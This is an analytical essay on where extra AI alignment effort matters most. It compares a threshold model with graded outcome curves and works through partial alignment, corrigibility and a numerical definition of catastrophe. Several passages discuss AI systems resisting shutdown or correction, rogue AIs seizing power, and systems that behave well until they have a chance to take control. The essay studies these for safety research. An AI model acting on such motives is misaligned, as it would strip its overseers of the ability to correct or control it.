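# Partial alignment, graded outcomes and the marginal value of AI safety work

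## The argument that safety work counts most at middling difficulty

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users intend. No known training method guarantees this for very powerful systems, and alignment gets harder to check as systems become more capable. Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains this difficulty by comparing it to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system much more competent than any human expert would be in the novice's position, and the results could be dire if the system's goals conflicted with theirs.

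Loss of control means that AI systems hold power that people did not choose to give them and cannot take back. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Loss of control could lead to an existential catastrophe but need not, and much of the disagreement over the value of safety work is about how often it would.

The marginal value of safety work is the expected gain from one more unit of effort, on top of whatever others will do anyway. It can be small even when the problem is very important, because an extra researcher may make little difference. According to a common argument, marginal value is greatest if alignment turns out to be moderately hard, since a little more effort changes the outcome only when the problem is neither so easy that it would be solved anyway nor so hard that the effort is wasted. Anthropic reasons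 this way when it aims its research at intermediate cases, "where AI safety research is most likely to have an outsized impact", and expects the same research to do little about the risk in the most pessimistic ones.

The reasoning looks sound if alignment either succeeds completely or fails completely. The implications are much less clear if alignment can be partial, so that a system shares most but not all of what people value, or behaves as intended in most but not all situations.

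### How hard alignment might be

Difficulty here means the amount of good safety effort needed for alignment to fully succeed. Nobody knows how large it is, so a careful person assigns a probability to each possibility. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the possibilities as a line with five labels: alignment might be trivial, as hard as the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as P versus NP, or impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Each person's probabilities form a curve over this line, and many disagreements about AI risk are really about where most of the probability should lie.

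Anthropic divides the range of difficulty into three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic scenarios, the techniques it had in 2023 are largely sufficient, and the main remaining dangers are things like misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic still sees value in its own work in the pessimistic scenarios, where it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot control such a system and sound the alarm. But that work aims to stop the technology, and the definition of difficulty above does not cover it.

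Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides Olah's line more finely, according to the technique that would be enough at each point. At level 1, systems are aligned by default. At level 2, it is enough to train a model towards behaviour that people rate highly; at level 3, AI-written feedback must also fill the gaps that human raters leave. From level 4 on, good behaviour under ordinary human feedback is not enough evidence of alignment, because a system clever enough to get perfect marks may have learned to produce whatever its raters want to see. Overseers then need methods for judging work that they could not judge unaided (level 4), AI systems that do research on such methods (level 5), and tools for reading a model's internal processes (level 6). At level 7, even these fail, and researchers must learn from experiments on dangerous systems that they can still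 contain. At level 8, abilities arrive too abruptly for experiments, so only theory worked out beforehand will work. Level 9 requires giving up deep learning, the technology behind all of today's leading models, and at level 10 no method exists.

Martin's scale ranks the levels without fixing the distances between them, and he suspects large jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8. Talking about "one more unit of effort" requires an amount, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to estimate in person-years. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Alignment has so far had somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000, with 10,000 as a middle figure. The author got these numbers by asking chatbots for rough estimates, and ChatGPT's figures for alignment were mostly well above Claude's.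 P versus NP lies beyond Apollo on Olah's line, yet mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into it, and the author guesses at a total of 6,000 to 60,000, about the same as for steam-engine safety. This suggests that past Apollo the line tracks how far the work depends on an idea that money can't be relied on to buy, rather than the amount of work, so a single axis of effort fits the easier end of the line better than the harder end.

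How hard alignment will be remains very uncertain. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, thought the language models of the time were pretty well aligned when he wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He still would not rule out Apollo-level difficulty, because the failures found up to then were ones that people could check directly. In early 2024 he had put a 20–25% chance on catastrophe just from training systems on tasks that reward long-run influence over the world, and in late 2025 he still considered this the most worrying source of risk. His colleague Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was more optimistic than ever, but he also called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

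Some of this disagreement is about what has to succeed. Leike argues that people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they need not align a superintelligence themselves. Hubinger likes the plan, but expects that aligning the automated researcher may already require solving some of the hard parts. Martin notes the same ambiguity in his own definition, which requires a technique to work "well enough". That could mean for systems of any intelligence, or only for systems able to reduce the danger from the others. A less ambitious target is less difficult to reach, so two people can give different difficulty estimates while expecting much the same events.

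### The threshold model

Write D for the difficulty and e for the effort that people will in fact make. On the threshold model the outcome has its full value, V, if e is at least as large as D, and no value at all if e falls short. Someone unsure about D has a density p over it, which means that the probability of a difficulty between two amounts is the area under p between them. The chance of success is the area under p up to e, and the expected value of the outcome is V times that area. Add a sliver of effort, and the area grows by the height of the curve at e times the width of the sliver. So, per unit of effort:

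marginal value = p(e) × V

Nothing else about the spread of beliefs matters. Worlds with difficulty below e are already safe, and a sliver of extra effort will not rescue those far above it. "Middling" is therefore slightly misleading. The worlds that count are those slightly too difficult for the effort people expect, and they sit in the middle of someone's beliefs only if that person expects effort to get about half way.

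Suppose, for example, that alignment has a difficulty of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, with credences of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15% respectively, and that present effort is 2 units.

| Difficulty | Credence | With 2 units | With 3 units | Gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | success | success | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | success | success | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | failure | success | 30 points |
| 4 | 25% | failure | failure | 0 |
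| 5 | 15% | failure | failure | 0 |

One more unit raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, and all of the gain comes from level 3. Levels 4 and 5 together hold 40% of the credence but contribute nothing to the gain, so a planner who accepts the model should ignore those worlds when choosing projects.

Pessimism affects this conclusion less than the amount of added effort does. Someone who assigns 5, 5, 10, 30 and 50% to the five levels gets only 10 points from the same extra unit, a third as much, but all of them still come from level 3. Two extra units would carry effort to level 4, which would provide 30 of the pessimist's 40 points. The advice to "work on the middling worlds" therefore applies to a person or an organisation adding a little to a given total. A government considering an Apollo-sized programme could accept the same model and target considerably harder worlds.

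The rows for the easy worlds may be wrong. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a post from around the end of 2025, presents a thought experiment in which the reader must build a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, with only pumps and simpler contraptions to learn from, and a mistake means death. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built one in 1769, left out the brakes, which pumps don't need, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Some readers replied that in Olah's steam-engine world, people can by definition test and correct as they go, so a world without second chances belongs at a harder level. That dispute is partly about labels. But Hubinger also allows that developers could fail in the steam-engine world. If carelessness can cause failure at levels 1 and 2, the starting figure of 30% is too high, and getting people to use existing techniques would help in the easy worlds.

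Martin raises the possibility that extra effort does harm if alignment is hard. A technique too weak to align a powerful system can still make it look aligned, more useful and easier to sell, so work on the technique speeds up AI development while hiding the misalignment. Under a strict threshold model, this harm doesn't count, because the hard worlds are already lost. The worry therefore assumes that something else might still save those worlds, such as a halt to development after a visible warning.

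### Why returns look roughly logarithmic

Because the argument depends so much on p(e), it would help to know something about its shape. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a default for when we know almost nothing about a problem's difficulty. His examples are an economical fusion reactor, Goldbach's conjecture in number theory, machine superintelligence, and a concrete description of human values, which is close to alignment. Such a problem needs to be solved only once, and people cannot estimate the resources it needs by counting similar jobs, as they could for giving every child a laptop. He defines difficulty as the threshold model does, so the problem is completely solved once D resources have gone in, "and not at all before that".

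What does it mean to have no idea how hard a problem is? Cotton-Barratt suggests a test: there is no amount X for which one would put more than 30% on the difficulty lying between X and 10X. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width, beliefs like that form a broad, low hump. He flattens the hump into a box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y. The width of the box is w = ln(y/x), and its height must be 1/w for the probabilities to add up to one. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is the share of the box to the left of z:

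chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Returns are logarithmic in the sense that every doubling of z adds the same amount, ln 2 divided by w. But each additional unit adds less as z grows. The derivative of the formula is 1/(zw), so a unit added after a hundred times the spending adds a hundredth as much. In the notation of the threshold model, this derivative is p(e) = 1/(ew).

If people have put in z units without finding a solution, and would have noticed one, they know that D is larger than z, so the part of the box to the left of z can be removed. Rescaling what is left raises the chance that the next unit succeeds to 1/(z × ln(y/z)). Cotton-Barratt gets nearly the same result by arguing that someone with no information about scale should start from a power law. After z units without success, this becomes a Pareto distribution, on which the next unit succeeds with probability α/z, where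 α governs how thick the tail is. Both results contain the factor 1/z, but this pattern fails where people know something definite about one end of the range. For example, if they know of a slow but certain method that needs 100,000 units, the probability is concentrated at that figure.

A rough estimate for alignment sets z at 10,000 person-years, the middle figure in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, and y at Apollo's 3.5 million. The box then implies that doubling all the work done so far would have about a 12% chance of solving the problem, and multiplying it by ten about a 39% chance. These results are only as good as the inputs, and they assume that the problem has a solution somewhere in the box. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project essay raised this last point, Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of the work should be multiplied by the chance that the task is possible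 at all, so a chance of one half would halve the value.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt converted these chances into values. If one more unit of work solves the problem with probability k/z, and B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the marginal benefit is kB/z. He points out that these factors match three criteria that evaluators already used informally to compare causes: scale (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (k). For a problem that may be soluble soon, k in the box model is the chance of eventual success divided by ln(y/z). Because of the logarithm, k seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. If two people agree on the chance of eventual success, but one sets the upper limit at one Apollo and the other at a hundred, their estimates of the value of the next person-year would differ by less than a factor of two.

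B needs more careful treatment for alignment than for fusion. A fusion reactor that arrives a year late delays cheap power by a year and is just as useful afterwards. Alignment has something like a deadline, which is the arrival of systems able to take control. If the solution misses that deadline, B has to represent the whole difference between a good future and a lost one.

Cotton-Barratt treats D as fixed. He grants that luck and the mix of resources also play a part, but expects their effect to be small. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) presents an economic model that makes luck central. A solver thinks up approaches, each either sound or flawed, but cannot tell which are which. Effort on a sound approach produces a breakthrough at random, at a higher rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard. A run of failures may therefore mean a bad approach or a hard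 problem, and the best policy in the model is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones.

Using a rate also changes the zeros in the table. In a simple case with one sound approach and breakthroughs at rate r per unit of effort, the chance of success after effort e is 1 − exp(−re), and a small extra unit of effort adds roughly r × exp(−re). For a given e, this gain is largest when r = 1/e, where the effort so far is about what a breakthrough takes on average, so the peak is again at middling difficulty. In a world ten times harder, the extra unit still adds about a quarter as much as at the peak, while in a world ten times easier it adds about a thousandth as much. Luck alone therefore weakens the argument, almost entirely for the harder worlds.

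### What counts as success

None of this changes the payoff. Wu's solver gets 1 for a breakthrough and nothing for coming close. Cotton-Barratt lists as an assumption that the solution arrives all at once, and when a reader asked whether binary success or failure was realistic, he agreed that it is not always a good model. It seems fine for Goldbach's conjecture, since a partial proof would not settle it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tentatively suggests that AI safety will be more like air safety or nuclear safety, where people add precautions until the system is safe enough, than like cryptography, where a single discovery can settle the matter. If that is right, the size of the gap between effort and difficulty should affect the outcome, but the threshold model gives a payoff of zero whether effort falls short by one unit or by a hundred.

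The zeros for levels 4 and 5 could be wrong in three ways. First, systems that fall short of full alignment may still care about some of what people value, or behave as intended in most situations, and so leave people with something worth having. Second, work that cannot prevent a loss of control may delay it by some years, which people could live through and perhaps put to use. Third, work that does not stop every disaster may turn one that would have ended humanity into one that humanity survives. Any of these could put a positive number in the last column of the table where the threshold model has a zero. Levels 4 and 5 together hold 40% of the credence, so the extra unit would have to add three quarters of the full value in those worlds to match the 30 points from level 3. If it added a tenth, the two levels would contribute 4 points.

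## What it means for alignment and its outcomes to come in degrees

Assigning a hard world a tenth of the full value, or any other figure, requires two scales that are easy to confuse. One measures how aligned an AI system is, based on what it tries to do, and the other measures how good the resulting world is. People disagree about whether a partly aligned system produces a partly good world. Defining the first scale by the second would make that claim true by definition. This would happen if, for example, we called a system 70% aligned when it would achieve 70% of the best feasible value with unlimited computing power.

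Alignment and the quality of outcomes can even move in opposite directions. Someone who wants to use AI to set up a dictatorship needs systems that do what they ask. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that such misuse requires alignment only up to a certain degree, which depends on the context, so making a system more aligned can make the world worse. Conversely, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that an AI that defies a human dictator might make the future better, if its values are better than the dictator's.

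### How much alignment is enough

Friederich and Dung, in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), criticise several assumptions behind the common demand to "solve the alignment problem", including that alignment is binary. Some formal work makes the same assumption. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a person deciding whether to let an AI choose which patients to treat. The AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and the paper leaves "partial alignment" for future research.

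Carlsmith sets a standard well short of perfection. His two goals are Safety, which means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits, which means having access to the main benefits of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task). Achieving both is "victory", achieving Safety without Benefits is "costly non-failure", and failing to achieve Safety is a failure of alignment.

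He also distinguishes three ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They handle it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for some tasks, such as mathematical research, or only in very restrictive settings. They solve it if they achieve both goals and can safely get the agents to do the main useful things they can do. Avoiding or handling the problem can still be a victory if people get the benefits another way, such as from narrower systems.

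None of this requires what Carlsmith calls complete alignment, where an AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. The classic argument for requiring it is that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals so hard, and resist correction so effectively, that any error in those goals drives the future to some worthless extreme. Carlsmith doubts several steps of this argument. People might limit the AI's options or keep the ability to shut it down, and the AI might have something like a rule against lying that restrains how it pursues its goals. He is also unsure how fragile human values are. There are now theorems on this question about proxies, which are objectives that resemble what people value without matching it.

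His standard is also weak because a developer can meet it while a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere, or while a less careful rival holds most of the power. The solution might also come too late to prevent a loss of control a year later. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea of solving alignment once and for all, because people's objectives differ, change over time and may be changed by AI. If people's objectives change, a system could become less aligned even if it stays the same.

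### Five ways to be partly aligned

An AI may share some human values but not others. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an imaginary AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. It has picked up a real human preference, yet the world it wants contains nothing people would value. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Types and degrees of alignment* describes more hopeful cases. A system with "friendly" alignment cares enough about people to spend resources preventing their extinction, and one with "human-level" alignment cares about people roughly as much as they typically care about one another. Mowshowitz doubts that either would be enough for long, given human history and competition between AIs much more capable than people.

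A system may instead behave well in most situations but not all. Mowshowitz calls this "fragile" alignment, and thinks it is the only kind that developers know how to produce in language models. The model acts in the general spirit of what its developers wanted in familiar circumstances, but often stops doing so in circumstances unlike its training, or when users find a trick that makes it misbehave. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses a more serious version of this worry, in which training produces a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn high reward, and then lead to catastrophe once the system meets unfamiliar inputs or gains more power. The share of situations in which a system behaves well is therefore a poor measure of this kind of alignment, because a system could pass 999 tests in 1,000 and fail the one in which it had a real chance to take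 control.

An AI might also accept correction only in some matters. For instance, it might let its operators shut it down and repair its mistakes but resist any attempt to change its aims. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction "corrigible". Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recall in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* that they proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014. They wanted highly capable systems that reliably help their programmers even though the systems "aren't yet perfectly aligned". This is difficult because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't achieve much once it is off.

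Alignment can also be partial across a population of AIs, with some aligned and others not. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Many AIs might do so separately and for different reasons, while they fight or trade with one another, with people and with more benign AIs. They might end up with all of civilisation or only a fraction of it, and Carlsmith counts the second case as a partial loss of control. The share of power that rogue AIs hold matters here, rather than their number. That share depends partly on how much power people hand over beforehand, because AIs that already run the companies, courts and armies have much less left to seize than one that has to break out of a secure laboratory.

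Finally, an AI may have bad aims that it can satisfy with limited resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, with a closed-ended one, such as having fun tonight. An AI with a strange goal that needs only one warehouse for a year has little reason to take the rest of the planet. However, they expect strong incentives to push developers towards AIs with open-ended goals, so we can't count on AIs having closed-ended ones. Strictly speaking, an AI with bad but limited aims isn't aligned at all, since it need not try to do anything that people want. It belongs in the list because people might keep much of what they have while living alongside it.

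These properties don't combine into a single percentage. Mowshowitz tries to rank six degrees of alignment, from fragile to robust, where the system reliably protects what people value even in circumstances very unlike its training. In between are friendly, human-level, "strict" alignment, where the AI follows some set of instructions to the letter, and "strawberry" alignment, where someone could ask it for two strawberries identical down to the cell and get them without disruptive side effects. A commenter objected that the items are of different types, because "fragile" describes an engineering approach, "strict" something like a mathematical mechanism, and the others how a system looks from the outside, and added that several fragile methods together might produce a robust system. The objection seems right. It isn't obvious whether a strict system is more aligned than a friendly one, so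 calling a system "half aligned" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which properties it has.

It also matters whom the system is aligned with. Mowshowitz lists ten types, including a genie that does exactly what one person says, a minion that does what the person meant, a public servant that carries out the will of the people, and a "Cincinnatus" that does what needs doing whether people like it or not. He thinks a machine can have at most one of these as its main target. The commenter replied that people manage to serve their families, communities and nations at once. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers often disagree about which object they are trying to align, as well as which properties it should have.

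### Is it better to be correctable or to share values?

Suppose that developers will fall short of full alignment but can choose between an AI that accepts correction imperfectly and one that only partly shares their values. Which would be more valuable?

The argument for correctability is that an AI that is 90% corrigible may help its developers find and fix its remaining faults, whereas an AI that shares 90% of their values has reason to resist when they try to add the missing 10%. A changed version of it would do less to promote what it values now. The paperclip maker illustrates this, since its concern for people's favourite colour gives it no reason to let them talk it out of making paperclips. Carlsmith relies on a similar kind of help when he asks for AIs in a "basin of corrigibility", which are safe and useful without complete alignment and choose to help keep the next generation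 that way.

The argument against correctability is that a correctable AI serves whoever corrects it. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses the complaint that an AI is easy to turn evil if it doesn't resist the attempt. People who fear that a thief, a coup leader or a coerced operator will control the AI may prefer one with partly decent values that refuses some of their instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to take this fear seriously, because they doubt that any human can be trusted with the power that comes from controlling a superhuman AI.

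Correctability is worth more if the main danger is a training mistake that honest developers would want to fix, and shared values are worth more if the main danger is the people in charge. The self-repair argument also doesn't work if the fault is in the AI's willingness to be corrected. An AI that accepts correction on everything else could score 90% on corrigibility and never score higher. The idea that near-corrigible systems drift towards full corrigibility is still a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on a system able to overpower its developers.

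### How good the resulting world is

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, though it says early writers treated it as a threshold event. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides it into three bands. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

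*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the same three bands by severity and persistence, as low on both, high on severity alone, and high on both. A mild but permanent loss fits none of them well. One example would be rogue AIs keeping a small part of the world forever and leaving everyone else in peace, which is among the outcomes that would give safety work value in a hard world.

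Bands rank disasters but don't measure how much worse one is than another. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a numerical scale. In its model, a designer decides whether to deploy an AI agent in some environment. The designer's preferences assign a reward to each state of that environment, and the value of a future is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. The paper defines four reference values and illustrates the important ones with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. In the example, a human player has spent a long time building a city, and the AI is supposed to help.

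| Reference value | What it measures | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | what an agent could achieve if it knew the environment and the designer's preferences | the designer's ideal city |
| Baseline, V∅ | what happens if nobody deploys the agent | the present city, which the player goes on improving |
| Orthogonal, V⊥ | a world unrelated to human preferences | random blocks, or nothing but air |
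| Worst case | what a capable and malicious agent would achieve | the city the designer most detests |

Theoretical papers often measure performance by its distance from the best case. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2021 definition on which a policy is "ε-value aligned" if its value is always within ε of the optimum. But an agent can fall far short of the optimum and still do good, so this distance doesn't distinguish harm from a smaller benefit. The worst case is also a poor reference point, because people usually fear an AI that does damage as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. People who clear a rainforest harm the animals in it, but much less than if they had set out to torture them.

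Baseline value separates help from harm, and orthogonal value shows how far below the baseline a disaster falls. Formally, orthogonal value is the expected value of a future that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and follows the simplest possible distribution, the one with the shortest computer program. For example, a very short program can pick every state at random with equal probability. Such a future has lost whatever people had built up, along with fortunate matches such as the one between human lungs and the oxygen in the air, which exists because people evolved on Earth.

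For any η between 0 and 1, a performance V is then η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

Performance is η-catastrophic if it falls below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a performance of 70 is 0.3-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values exactly for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose opposite edges join up. The designer wants the state to be near one randomly chosen square and far from another. Past human effort has already brought it fairly near the good square, and at each step further effort has an 80% chance of moving it one square closer. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position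 chosen without regard to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one. A performance of 3.9, halfway between the two values, would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic.

A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but by so little that η is close to 0. An AI that levels the Minecraft city and leaves random blocks behind has brought the world down to orthogonal value, so η is 1. If it destroys half of what the player valued, η is about 0.5. A malicious AI would do worse than level the city. Marklund and colleagues imagine a designer with a phobia of spiders, for whom the worst outcome is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. A random jumble of blocks will almost never contain such buildings or a beautiful park. Their argument that the simplest distribution also avoids both extremes is informal. The random distribution can be written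 in 12 symbols of Python, and no program that short seems able to describe a park or a spider.

If zero in the threshold model means orthogonal value and full value means the best case, a world that never deploys powerful AI lies somewhere in between. On the grid, this world is the baseline and lies near the top, at 7.8 out of a maximum of 10. Those numbers were chosen for the example, and someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence would put the baseline much nearer the bottom. Either way, Carlsmith's "costly non-failure" has positive value, so work that leads to a halt does too.

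### What the definition leaves out

Because η cannot exceed 1, the levelled city and the city of spiders get the same score. Assessing outcomes worse than an empty world therefore requires looking at V itself.

V is also an average over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and their own preferences, and over the different agents that the design process might produce. Suppose again that the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. If 90% of the possible agents leave the world at 100 and the other 10% reduce it to 0, the average is 90, the same as if every agent reduced it to 90. If the good agents instead raise the world to 120, the average is 108 and the design isn't catastrophic for any η, even though there is a 10% chance that the value falls to 0. Averaging is fine for estimating marginal value, which is itself an expected gain, but the average doesn't show how likely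 a catastrophe is.

The baseline depends on what everyone else would do if nobody deployed the agent. In their examples, Marklund and colleagues assume that human activity would then tend to improve things, though they admit that one can contrive cases in which the baseline falls below the orthogonal value. A less contrived problem is that a rival might deploy a worse AI instead. This would lower the baseline, so the same ruined city would count as a smaller drop. That may be the right comparison for a company deciding whether to deploy, but it doesn't measure how bad the city's condition is.

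Only the designer's preferences count. If the designer is a would-be dictator, an AI that helps him seize power performs above the baseline, however bad the result is for everyone else. If the formula used his subjects' preferences instead, the same result could count as a catastrophe. The formula provides no way to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and it includes the interests of AIs only if the designer cares about them. Carlsmith thinks that some AIs may well be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, and he worries that people might keep control of them unjustly.

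## Where effort counts most when outcomes are continuous

An outcome curve replaces the threshold model's single jump from no value to full value. It gives the outcome's value for each shortfall, the amount by which effort falls below the difficulty. The value is 1 if effort reaches the difficulty, and 0 means a world with nothing people care about. We can work out what each shape of curve would imply without knowing which shape fits alignment.

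### From a step to a curve

An outcome curve describes a single world with a fixed difficulty, in which people get a better outcome if they fall short by less. It is easy to confuse with the smooth curve that comes from uncertainty about the difficulty. As the Global Priorities Project essay points out, someone who is unsure about the difficulty will expect the chance of success to rise gradually with effort, even if every possible world has a sharp threshold for success.

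Write v(e − d) for the value of the outcome when effort e meets difficulty d. If effort falls short, e − d is negative and its size is the shortfall. Someone with a density p over the difficulty then has

expected value = V × ∫ p(d) × v(e − d) dd

where the integral runs over all difficulties and V is again the full value. A sliver of extra effort doesn't change how hard the problem is, so p stays the same, but it reduces the shortfall in every world that has one. Differentiating with respect to e gives

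marginal value = V × ∫ p(d) × v′(e − d) dd

Here v′ is the slope of the outcome curve, or the value gained per unit reduction in the shortfall. It is zero in worlds where alignment already succeeds. A harder world adds a lot to the integral if it is probable and lies on a steep part of the curve. How bad the outcome is doesn't matter by itself, since a terrible outcome that effort cannot improve adds nothing.

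The threshold model is a special case. Its step is the limit of a short ramp, on which the value rises from 0 to 1 as the shortfall shrinks from h to 0. The ramp's slope is 1/h for difficulties between e and e + h and zero elsewhere, so the integral is the average of p over that interval. As h approaches zero, the average approaches p(e), and the marginal value becomes p(e) × V, as before.

The slopes of any curve that climbs from 0 to 1 add up to 1, so the integral is an average of p over the worlds that are too hard, weighted by slope. A step puts all the weight on the worlds just out of reach, while a gentler curve spreads it over harder ones. If p is flat across the whole range, every set of weights gives the same average, so the shape of v affects which worlds the marginal value comes from but not the total.

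If p isn't flat, its shape also affects the total. Someone whose density is still rising at e, because they think alignment is probably much harder than people's efforts can match, should value extra effort more on a gentle curve than on a step, and someone whose density is falling should value it less. The density in the Global Priorities Project essay's box is falling, because beliefs that are even on a logarithmic scale have a density proportional to 1/d. With those beliefs, if value declines in a straight line and reaches zero when the difficulty is twice the present effort, the marginal value of effort is 69% of what it is in the threshold model. If value reaches zero only when the difficulty is ten times the present effort, the marginal value is 26% of the threshold figure. So the value of partial success does not by itself make safety work more valuable, and on one of the most natural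 assumptions about difficulty it makes the next unit of effort less valuable.

The slopes also add up to less if the curve never reaches zero. If the worst failure still left people with half the full value, the slopes would add up to only a half, so effort would be worth half as much on flat beliefs.

### Five worlds and three curves

The table uses the earlier example, with difficulties from 1 to 5 units, credences of 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15%, and a present effort of 2 units. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment. On the fragile curve, a shortfall of one unit removes nine tenths of the value. On the linear curve, each unit of shortfall removes a quarter. On the tolerant curve, the first unit removes only a twentieth, and the serious losses come with later units. The gains are from raising effort from 2 units to 3, in hundredths of the full value.

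| Curve (illustration) | Value at shortfalls of 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Gain from level 3 | Gain from level 4 | Gain from level 5 | Total gain | Share from levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Fragile | 1, 0.10, 0.02, 0.005 | 27 | 2 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 8% |
| Linear | 1, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 17.5 | 57% |
| Tolerant | 1, 0.95, 0.80, 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 6 | 11.3 | 87% |

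At level 5, for example, the third unit reduces the shortfall from 3 to 2, which raises the value on the tolerant curve from 0.40 to 0.80. Level 5 has a credence of 15%, so the expected gain is 6 points.

The fragile curve gives hard worlds almost as little weight as the step does, though never exactly zero. A planner who uses it can still ignore levels 4 and 5 and lose very little. The case for working on those levels therefore has to show that a partly aligned system would leave people with noticeably more as the shortfall shrinks, not just that it would leave them with something.

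Hard worlds get their largest share on the tolerant curve, where failure is mildest, because preventing a small failure gains almost nothing if that failure does almost no harm. Level 3 has the highest credence, yet the third unit improves its outcome only from 0.95 to 1. The tolerant curve is steep at large shortfalls, where the hard worlds are, whereas the fragile curve is steep just short of success and nearly flat at its low end, where the hard worlds are.

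Anyone who justifies work on hard worlds by appealing to mild failures must therefore accept that less is at stake overall. With 2 units of effort, the expected value is already 84.5 points out of 100 on the tolerant curve, compared with 33.6 on the fragile one. The hard worlds also gain no more in absolute terms on the tolerant curve than on the linear one. Levels 4 and 5 together contribute 10 points on the linear curve and 9.75 on the tolerant one, but their share of the total rises from 57% to 87% because level 3 contributes very little on the tolerant curve.

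The order of the totals is reversed for the pessimist in the earlier example, who assigns 5, 5, 10, 30 and 50% to the five levels. For this person, the third unit is worth 10 points on the step, 12.2 on the fragile curve, 22.5 on the linear one and 25 on the tolerant one. Half of the pessimist's credence is on level 5, where the third unit adds nothing on the step.

Even when outcomes are continuous, a little more effort makes no difference in a world that is hard enough. If the value of the outcome reaches its floor at a shortfall of 5 units, a world with a shortfall of 20 adds nothing to the marginal value of effort, just as on the threshold model. Measuring the shortfall in units of effort is also a problem. The Global Priorities Project essay notes that a research question often splits into smaller ones, but that one of these may account for nearly all of the difficulty. If alignment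 is like that, people could do 80% of the work in person-years and still lack the one idea that the rest depends on. The outcome might then be no better than if they had done 20%, even if it would improve smoothly with partial progress on the hard part.

### When getting closer makes things worse

A smaller shortfall may sometimes be worse, contrary to every curve in the table. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) thinks that near misses may contain more suffering than a complete loss of control. Most AIs that escape control would have goals unrelated to people or other sentient beings. A nearly successful project might instead produce an AI whose goal does refer to such beings, but which, because of a programming mistake, creates terrible conditions for them and fills as much of the universe as it can with them.

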